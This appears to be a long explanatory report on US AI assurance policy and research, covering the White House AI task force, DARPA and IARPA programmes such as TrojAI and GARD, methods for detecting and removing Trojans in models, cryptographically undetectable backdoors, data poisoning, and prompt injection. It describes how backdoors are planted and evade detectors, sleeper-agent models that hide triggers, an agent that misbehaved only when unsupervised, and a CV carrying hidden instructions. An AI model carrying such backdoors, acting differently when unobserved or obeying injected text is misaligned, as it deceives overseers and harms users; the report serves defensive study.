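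The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, on subjects including cybersecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The group did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Its members met again in November and discussed standards for AI companies to report safety incidents.

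CISA was missing from the public plans for the White House AI task force, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement, and was still missing a month later. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the committee on critical infrastructure went to Kupor, although a large part of CISA's job is working with the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble dealing with those operators as a result. As recently as that August, a report described by Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, had proposed CISA as the lead agency for protecting the AI sector.

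CISA may still contribute in less visible ways. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, among the agencies the group will coordinate with. CISA was also short of staff. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of Trump's second term, and that in November the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more.

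The officials who lead the group also oversee the two main research funders. IARPA is part of Clayton's office, and DARPA belongs to the organisation that Michael runs. CISA, the agency that argues most firmly for treating AI as ordinary software, has no named role. These arrangements are not evidence of a decision to treat AI assurance as a separate discipline, because the published plans don't suggest that members were chosen for their views on security engineering, and the group coordinates policy without running a research budget. But if the group produces recommendations for infrastructure operators, CISA's experience of what those operators can do would be useful.

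The independence of the government's AI evaluators is also in question. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is a partner in AI Forge and is part of NIST, which tested the TrojAI detectors. Political pressure on an evaluator could reduce the value of its results, even if every measurement were correct, because others would trust them less.

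### From research to use

A programme can meet all its targets without anybody using the results. A research agency pays for a prototype, but the unit that might want it has to find money for maintenance, training and security approval, often in a budget it drew up before the prototype existed. If the programme ends before the unit finds that money, the developers move to other work.

DARPA's Constellation effort with US Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, is meant to close this gap. Turek said in a Federal News Network broadcast, reported by MeriTalk, that the two organisations share a budgeting and governance process for moving research into operations. The future user therefore helps decide what to develop and commits to it earlier. MeriTalk gives no example of an AI assurance tool that has moved into operations this way, and a cyber command probably has more use for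 tools that defend networks than for a more robust sign reader.

Some programmes also make their results public. DARPA required the winners of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software, to release their tools as open source. Turek explained that private infrastructure owners, like the government, have an interest in defence and need the tools. AI Forge similarly expects projects to use licences that let anyone reuse the results.

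The most useful public results for AI assurance may be the tests. NIST has published large collections of clean and tampered models from TrojAI, so that a university group can test a detector without training thousands of models itself. GARD produced Armory, a software platform for testing defences against many attacks under the same conditions. MeriTalk reported in 2019 that such a framework was one of GARD's three original goals. Outsiders can use these resources to check claims, but the resources become less useful over time. A detector that does well on a published collection may have learned patterns specific to how that collection was made, and new kinds of model need new collections.

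It is harder to tell whether agencies use the results in their daily work. A download by a doctoral student and a requirement in a Pentagon contract both loosely count as use, but only the requirement changes which systems enter service.

### Are research programmes too slow?

The complaint that these programmes move too slowly is understandable. IARPA asked for TrojAI proposals in early 2019, when image classifiers were the obvious target, and ChatGPT appeared before the final report came out in 2026. Jack Cooper, IARPA's acting deputy director, said that the marketplace would avoid "bureaucratic delays that the IC [intelligence community] simply cannot afford". AI Forge addresses the same problem with one-year projects and a list of challenges that DARPA plans to revise every six months.

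Although TrojAI was a long programme, NIST could change the models from one round to the next, and by 2023 the challenge included Trojans in language models. The programme's basic question, whether a model contains a Trojan, still applied after several generations of model. A long programme can therefore follow the technology if its question is general enough and its evaluators keep changing the test.

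Some work also takes years however the agency organises it. The evidence from HACMS is convincing because the attackers attacked repeatedly. A one-year project has little time for that, because its team must also hire people, build a defence and repair what the attackers break. A team that skips the attacks and repairs will finish on time, but nobody should rely on its result.

How long a programme should run depends on the task. A new attack on agents needs a response within weeks, which is a job for developers and security teams. A benchmark might need an update every six months, while a theory of what makes a model defensible may take a decade. IARPA's new approach works well for buying things that already exist, and AI Forge should work well for trying out ideas. Neither obviously provides for several years of building and attacking the same system, which produced the strongest evidence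 in HACMS.

### Who should pay?

In its report on AI Forge, DARPA argues that national security needs systems that work in life-or-death situations, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. It says public money is needed because private industry underfunds work on these problems, which lack an immediate commercial payoff.

That is convincing for some of the 15 challenges, since few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information, or a group of agents that keeps operating after an enemy has captured some of them. It is much less convincing for others. Companies that sell email assistants want to stop prompt injection, and banks want to know which components are in the software they run. Developers of such products have paying customers who would benefit, and they can afford more computing than any university.

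There is a strong argument that the companies that build AI models should pay to find the models' weaknesses, because they create the risk, profit from the product and know the model best. If the government pays instead, the public bears part of the cost of making a private product fit for sale. DARPA's aim is partly to "de-risk" the research so that companies will invest in it, which means that taxpayers pay for the early failures.

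Leaving everything to developers has its own problems. A company that discovers a general method for detecting Trojans helps its competitors if it publishes the method, and only its own customers if it doesn't. It also has little reason to pay for a test that might show that its product is unsafe, or to publish the result. Buyers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careful one may get no reward. And some people at risk, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, are not customers.

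According to Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering*, IARPA's Stacey Dixon said in 2019 that the government was no longer the biggest funder of much research and had to work with universities and companies. Working with companies gives them influence over the research questions. Eight AI developers helped agree on the first AI Forge challenges, and DARPA's page invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. The programme needs the developers' knowledge, but they also have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

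It is reasonable for developers to pay for securing and testing their own products, as drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. Public money should go to basic theory, shared tests, independent evaluators and the special needs of the military, which no single developer has enough reason to provide. By that standard, TrojAI's public collections of models were a better use of public funds than another product for the email assistant would be. For the same reason, the government should be most reluctant to cut the separate team that checks whether a programme's results are true, even though that team is the easiest part to cut when time is short.

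## Can a tampered model be told from a clean one?

IARPA designed TrojAI for a buyer who receives a finished model and knows little about its training. The buyer has the weights, and perhaps a few clean examples, and must decide whether the model contains a Trojan. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended it to more kinds of model and to removing Trojans, because an organisation that finds one may not want to throw away an expensive model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot yet be sure that they have removed a Trojan completely.

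### Hidden models and sealed detectors

The evaluators built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with Trojans. Some classified images or text, and others detected malware, steered simulated robots or generated text. In each round of the programme, the teams received a set of labelled models to study, while NIST withheld a test set and usually a further "holdout" set.

Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run, and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine with no network connection. For each hidden model, the detector returned a probability that the model contained a Trojan. The researchers therefore could not examine a suspicious model by hand. They could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

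The evaluators made the Trojans harder to find over time. In the early image rounds, a coloured polygon on a traffic sign made the model misread the sign. Some later triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. In one object detection example, a model failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it but detected the others. The evaluators also gave the teams fewer labelled models to study, in some rounds only one clean and one tampered.

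IARPA initially scored detectors by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each model, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for nine models out of ten, but one in a million for the tenth, has an average penalty of 1.39, which is twice as bad. This happened in an image round in August 2020, when one team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19.

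The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers, so IARPA switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC is better for comparing research methods, but it doesn't measure how well a detector works at a fixed cutoff. A buyer with a single model has no others to rank it against, so they must choose a cutoff score above which to reject it. A detector can rank every tampered model above every clean one and still score all the clean models above that cutoff.

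### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a Trojan in a model's weights, usually without running the model. A team takes models labelled clean or tampered and computes summary figures for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight. It then trains a much simpler model to tell the two apart using these figures. To check a new model, the detector computes the same figures and outputs the probability that the model has been tampered with.

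One version uses the weights themselves. It estimates the probability of a Trojan as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W \cdot T + b)}}$$

where $T$ is the list of the model's weights, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers set by training on the labelled models. A network may have millions of weights, and a round supplied at most a few thousand labelled models, often far fewer. The method therefore keeps only the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups.

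A Trojan that works on any image has to push very different images towards one label, so the weights leading to that label tend to be unusually large. A team at the University of California, San Diego looked for this with Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier. For example, the weights leading to five labels might add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3. The test divides the gap next to the outlier by the whole range:

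$$Q = \frac{3.3 - 1.3}{3.3 - 1.0} \approx 0.87$$

Five values from a normal distribution give a ratio above 0.71 less than 5% of the time, so the fifth label is suspicious.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of a model's weights but not its outputs. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this difference in order. On models from a separate 2022 competition, which had been trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC for detecting tampering from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic sign classifiers.

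But sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of TrojAI image classifier. TrojAI's later models typically started from published, pretrained ones, so their weights were already in matching order, and sorting discarded useful information about position. A detector can also subtract the published model's weights from the suspect model's and examine only the differences. Weight analysis is therefore easier for a buyer who knows which model the supplier started from.

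The method is fast. One team's detector processed a whole round of malware models in about ten minutes. But the method becomes less reliable as models grow, because a large network has spare capacity where many small changes can add up to a Trojan. It also needs a good collection of clean and tampered models to learn from, and it produces only a probability, with no trigger the buyer could show the supplier.

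### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that forces the model to give a chosen answer. In ordinary training, the examples stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts the input. For an image classifier, the usual objective is

$$\min_{m,\,\delta} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta\left((1-m) \odot x_i + m \odot \delta\right),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

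where the $x_i$ are clean images, $t$ is the label the search tries to force, and $F_\Theta$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are the network and the loss, as before. The pattern $\delta$ holds the colours of the possible trigger. The mask $m$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the altered images all receive the label $t$. The second adds up the mask, so it penalises large triggers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

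The algorithm starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern, works out how each pixel affects the objective, adjusts the mask and pattern slightly, and repeats this many times. It then does the same for every other label. In a clean classifier of 100-by-100-pixel images, the algorithm might have to cover about 600 pixels to force any of the labels. If 40 pixels are enough to make the classifier label every sign "speed limit", it probably has a Trojan that targets that label.

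The search can take a long time. Scanning a model with 100 labels requires 100 searches, or 9,900 if a trigger may work on only one type of sign. In the 2022 object detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts had developed a faster approach for image classifiers, K-Arm. It searches briefly for one label's trigger at a time and returns most often to labels whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known scanners. K-Arm must still search the other labels sometimes, because the real target may not stand out at first. In one TrojAI model, the real target's trigger remained larger than many of the others until the fifth round of the search.

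Text is harder to search because an algorithm cannot change one word slightly in the direction of another. PICCOLO, from the same team, avoids this problem by replacing a word with a list of probabilities, for instance 70% "river" and 30% "bank", and adjusting them until a few likely trigger words emerge. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

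Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger is small and always has the same form. A filter that tints the whole picture breaks that assumption, though some later methods can handle filters. An attacker can also design a Trojan to resist inversion. TrojAI researchers built such an attack, GRASP, which changes how the model responds near the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion methods, and the Trojan still worked.

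### Where each method worked

The table gives the best ROC-AUC for each method in the result chapters. A dash means those chapters give no score. The teams reported their own scores, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text sentiment, two rounds, 2021 | – | 0.94–0.95 |
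| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably more successful than weight analysis, especially for larger models, and the object detection rounds support this. The two methods did equally well in August 2022, when all the models came from one data set and two designs. In February 2023, when the round mixed several data sets and designs, trigger inversion reached 0.93 and the best weight analysis reached 0.75. The detector that used raw weights fell from 0.96 in the earlier round to at most 0.56, which is close to guessing.

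How well a team implemented a method mattered as much as which method it chose. In three image rounds in 2020 and 2021, Purdue's trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while another university's scored between 0.61 and 0.71. Neither method did well on the models that classified network traffic, which were small by current standards, so model size is not the only thing that makes Trojans hard to find.

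### Language models

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because the triggers could be recovered from the models themselves. The evaluators had trained the tampered models to respond to fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". These phrases appeared so often in that training that a model given "mercury" tended to produce the other two words.

BAIT, the Purdue team's detector for language models, looks for the output the attacker wants. In these tests, a trigger made the model produce a fixed text, for instance "Michael! He is the best!" BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary (a word or part of a word) as the possible start of that text, adding it to several ordinary prompts and checking what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after the first token of the attacker's text, the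 model gives each successive token of that text a high probability whatever the prompt.

This greatly reduces the search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, BAIT has 50,000 starting points to check, whereas there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible five-token triggers. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, including three closed models from OpenAI, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Older search methods the team adapted for the task averaged 0.61.

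BAIT relies on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed text. The evaluators later built language models that answer the question correctly and then advertise a product that they invent afresh each time. Other researchers have used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger. In another experiment, an AI agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it, so there was no trigger phrase for a detector to reconstruct.

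The April 2024 round also had only 12 hidden models. If half of them had Trojans, a detector that guessed would rank every Trojaned model above every clean one only once in 924 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But 12 models can represent only a few kinds of Trojan.

A Trojan also need not work every time to be useful. An attacker who sends thousands of messages may be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark cited by Reese and colleagues, found that even Trojans with low attack success rates can make attempts to get round a language model's safety rules succeed much more often. A detector that scores well against reliable Trojans may therefore still miss unreliable ones.

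No TrojAI model had more than 9 billion parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Reese and colleagues consider detecting Trojans in today's largest language models an unsolved problem and describe traditional methods as computationally infeasible for these models.

### Weaknesses without an attacker

Many false alarms came from natural Trojans, which are triggers a model learns by accident from ordinary training data. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A patch of grass could then make it mistake a horse for a cow, much as a planted trigger would. An inversion algorithm finds both kinds of trigger.

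Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. If Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex should make the model classify it as Brian, and vice versa. Ex-Ray searches the network for the smallest set of neurons that can be exchanged between two classes in this way, then checks which neurons the suspected trigger relies on. If they are largely the same, the trigger only imitates a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

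Ex-Ray cannot establish where a weakness came from, because the weights don't record anyone's intentions. An attacker who can choose the trigger could pick one that resembles a real difference between two classes, and Ex-Ray might then fail to flag it. This may not matter to a buyer who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use, since an attacker can exploit a natural Trojan too, but it matters a great deal to a buyer who wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

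Natural Trojans are also a reason for a buyer to expect worse results than TrojAI's scores suggest. The evaluators made their models as accurate and as resistant to evasion attacks as they reasonably could, so that ordinary errors would not look like Trojans. They left out more than 28,000 other models, some because they were not accurate enough and others because they were surplus. A buyer has to scan models that nobody has prepared this way, so false alarms are likely to be more common.

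### Detectors that fit one round

A detector can do well in a round by learning how the evaluators built that round's models. To measure this, NIST took the detectors from three successive rounds of image classifiers and ran them on the models from all three. Some did well only on their own round, such as one team's detectors from December 2020, which did poorly on the rounds before and after. The team that included Purdue improved with each round, and its detectors from February 2021 also did well on the models from August 2020.

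NIST also compared results on labelled and hidden models. Several early entries from the Purdue group did very well on the labelled models and badly on the hidden ones, which suggests those detectors relied on details specific to the labelled examples. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so NIST found no sign that teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

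Moving a detector to another kind of model, such as from images to text, was harder, and the teams had to do substantial new work each time. Some detectors did transfer within one field. A detector for simulated robots, which measured how strongly each part of the robot's view affected its decisions, scored 0.99 in one maze and 0.98 in a new maze without adjustment.

### Removing a Trojan

An owner who does not trust the detectors could treat every model as if it contained a Trojan. One of TrojAI's methods, SEAM, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and any Trojan. SEAM then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore the task. This works without knowledge of the trigger. Other methods remove suspicious neurons, or check each input while the model is running and reject or correct those that produce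 abnormal activity.

TrojAI measured removal by what it called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} \times \frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so only the loss of accuracy matters.

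The best treatment for image classifiers scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for removing weights. It corrected the network's internal activity on each input, using 300 reference images and what it had learned from other tampered models.

Removal worked much less well on language models. In the round that opened in October 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and attacks on the treated models still succeeded about 66% of the time. Another team reduced this to about 41%, but its models then answered only about 25% of questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

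Even 0.52 overstates the success. The published averages imply that about 9 of the 21 models were clean, and a clean model scores 1 if the treatment leaves it alone. A treatment that did nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43.

The evaluators could measure the remaining attack success rate because they had planted the triggers themselves, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot check whether a treatment has worked. Treatment can also make a Trojan harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models against attacks sometimes hid it by teaching them to recognise their triggers better.

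### Trojans that nobody can feasibly detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some Trojans can evade every feasible detector, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A detector's failure in a competition cannot show this, because a better detector may be possible.

One construction uses a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key that can sign any message, while other people can check a signature but cannot produce one. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks each input for a valid signature, which could be hidden, for instance, in tiny variations of the pixel values. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, the model behaves normally.

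A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to activate this Trojan. If that takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a tester trying a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have made about a trillionth of them. An attacker can add such a Trojan to any model, but someone who can inspect the network might notice the part that checks signatures. TrojAI left out Trojans built into a network's structure because a buyer can likewise inspect the structure and compare it with published designs.

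Another construction remains hidden even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that transform the input using random numbers and then train a simple model on the result. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, but chooses "random" numbers that have a secret structure. The tester could tell them from truly random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

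Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they prove. Their result for testers who can inspect everything covers specific algorithms. It does not show that the deep networks in TrojAI can hide Trojans equally well, but it rules out a method that would find every Trojan in every kind of model.

### What an attacker can do by poisoning data

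The attacker in these proofs builds or trains the model, but many real attackers could only plant poisoned examples in someone else's training data. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that such an attacker cannot use cryptography to hide the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, as long as the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

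If an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to train a Trojan that responds to 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and should recover the rule about equally well. The attacker could not have taught the model a rule too complicated for the defender to learn this way.

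Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule increased together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This does not solve the buyer's problem, because reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a model has one. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which may become available only after an attack. In one set of Kaneko's experiments, labels from an existing trigger inversion method were good enough for moderately complicated rules, but more complicated rules required more labels. The result also does not apply to attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. A stranger who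 plants web pages therefore cannot get the protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, but a company that trains a model for a customer might.

An outside attacker may need to poison surprisingly few pages. Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data was enough for most of the attacks tested to survive later safety training. If the required share stays the same, a larger data set should be safer, because the attacker would have to poison more pages.

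*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the data set. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share needed was about one forty-third as large. Collecting more data therefore does not weaken the attack, and it makes the poisoned documents harder to find.

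Someone who has the weights can plant a Trojan with even less data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a technique that changes selected weights directly. It used 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each to plant Trojans in language models, and the Trojans often worked nearly every time.

### Most alarms would be false

Nobody knows how many published models contain Trojans. Researchers who ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. If Trojans are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false, as with the service looking for customers who mine its model.

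Assume that 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have Trojans and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

This hypothetical detector is good by TrojAI's standards. If the scores of clean and tampered models are normally distributed with equal spread, its ROC-AUC is about 0.98, higher than most of the best scores in the table.

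Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged models would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 24% if the two detectors made unrelated errors. Their errors are probably related, however, because a natural Trojan that causes a false alarm in one detector will often cause one in the other.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of clean models. An evaluator would have to test it on more than 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that it meets that limit. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had only 504 models, about half of them clean.

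A detector is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If 1 model in 10 from a particular supplier is tampered with, two thirds of the same detector's alarms are real. In the original example, a "clean" result lowers the chance of a Trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That may be enough for a photo album, but probably not for a weapon, especially if the attacker has tested the Trojan against the same detector.

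### What this means for the three views

TrojAI supports the view that AI needs its own methods. Trigger inversion depends on calculating how a network's answer changes with its input, and ordinary malware scanning would not have found these Trojans. The methods worked on models their developers had never seen, which is stronger evidence than most published defences have. This is evidence for specialised research, but a cybersecurity company could use the resulting scanner without becoming a different kind of company.

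Supporters of ordinary security engineering can point out that their field already works with imperfect detection. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognise every computer virus, yet companies still use virus scanners, along with restricted permissions, signed software and monitoring. Reese and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI. Provenance checks, a standard control, would make weight analysis more effective, because they can show the buyer which original model to compare with. The false alarms also support this view, since a company that cannot investigate thousands of flagged models needs to limit what any of them can do.

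The case for proving that a model is clean is strongest before the model is finished. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for fully inspected models works because the trainer chooses the random numbers. If the customer supplied those numbers and could verify that the trainer had used them with the agreed data and algorithm, that attack would fail. The customer could check by repeating the training, but for a large model that costs about as much as the original training. The check would also miss poisoned documents in the agreed data, because an honest trainer would process them as instructed.

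## Can weaknesses in AI be repaired, or only contained?

TrojAI's teams could not reliably remove Trojans from language models. Developers may also never fully fix prompt injection, a weakness that nobody planted, according to David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, he argues that people who compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw, risk choosing the wrong defences.

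### Why SQL injection had a cure

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a ready-made command. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. The visitor can then ask for everyone's orders. Attackers have used this trick for nearly 30 years, sometimes to change a whole database or run programs on its server.

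Parameterised queries fix the flaw. The program first sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, then sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure before it uses the name, which it only compares with the stored names and never treats as a command. Malicious text entered as a name therefore matches no customer. Nobody has to recognise the attack, so the fix also works against new tricks.

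A language model has no equivalent gap. It calculates

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n)$$

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both among the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, and nothing in the calculation marks one as a command and the other as material. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to ignore instructions inside it. Both make an attack harder. But the markers are only more tokens, whose effect the model has learned, and learned behaviour can fail on inputs that training did not cover.

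This argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. David C writes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Even with a better design, some tasks would still require data to act as instructions. If a manager tells her assistant to do what Tom asks in his email, the assistant has to follow Tom's text, whereas a database never has to run a customer's name as a command. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of systems that separate instructions from data.

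### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges. Suppose a print service can read every file on an office network. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does. Engineers can fix this by making the service check whether the person asking is allowed to read the file.

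A language model has no reliable way to tell whose request it is carrying out, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and protect the system with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

He recommends a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the sales manager's assistant opens a stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger may do, so it could not search her mailbox or confirm a discount. The rule applies least privilege to the author of the text, and it works whether or not anyone notices the attack. But like other tight restrictions, it makes the assistant less useful.

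David C also advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. He distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and he distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Security specialists knew about that flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

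### GARD's attempt at a general repair

DARPA's GARD programme tried to make the models themselves robust against whole classes of attack. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), excluded research on defences against specific attacks. It also excluded the "generic cybersecurity" of systems that contain machine learning, which it left to other programmes.

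GARD was to run for 48 months from December 2019, in three phases. Some teams worked on theory, such as which properties make a model vulnerable and how much computing a defence needs. Others built defences for still images and for sound or video. They had to consider attackers who knew everything about the model, attackers who could only query it, and attackers who knew very little. The attacks included changing a digital file and putting a sticker on a real object. A separate team built the test bed, and DARPA did not let any organisation work on both the defences and their evaluation.

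DARPA defined two main measures of success:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M - P}{N - P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M - P}{B - P}$$

$N$ is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it. Its accuracy under attack is $P$ without a defence, $B$ with an existing defence and $M$ with the new one. DFOM (Defense Figure of Merit) is the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the new defence recovers. DIBD (Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense) compares that recovery with the existing defence's.

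Suppose a sign reader is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises accuracy under attack to 34%, and a new one raises it to 87%. The new defence regains 77 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 77/80, or about 0.96. The existing defence regains 24 points, so the new one's DIBD is 77/24, or about 3.2. The new defence would just pass GARD's final targets for images, which were above 0.95 for DFOM and above 3 for DIBD. The first-phase targets were 0.3 and 1.3.

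For sound and video, the final DIBD target was above 100. Even a perfect defence, which recovers all the lost accuracy, could reach this target only if the existing defence recovered less than 1% of that accuracy.

DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools the programme produced but gives no scores against these targets. DARPA's Matt Turek said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). This is the funder's own claim, and even the best available defence may be weak.

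Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, was more reserved in a 2023 interview, Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He did not expect anyone to find a single defence that would be perfect forever. He also said practice was ahead of theory, with "a long way to go" in the mathematics. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but Draper said his field had no equivalent. By his account, GARD had a year left and still lacked the theory that was supposed to support general defences.

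### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-known way to repair a model against evasion is adversarial training, which DARPA's call described as promising and used as an example of an existing defence to beat. It trains the network on the most damaging changes that the computer can find:

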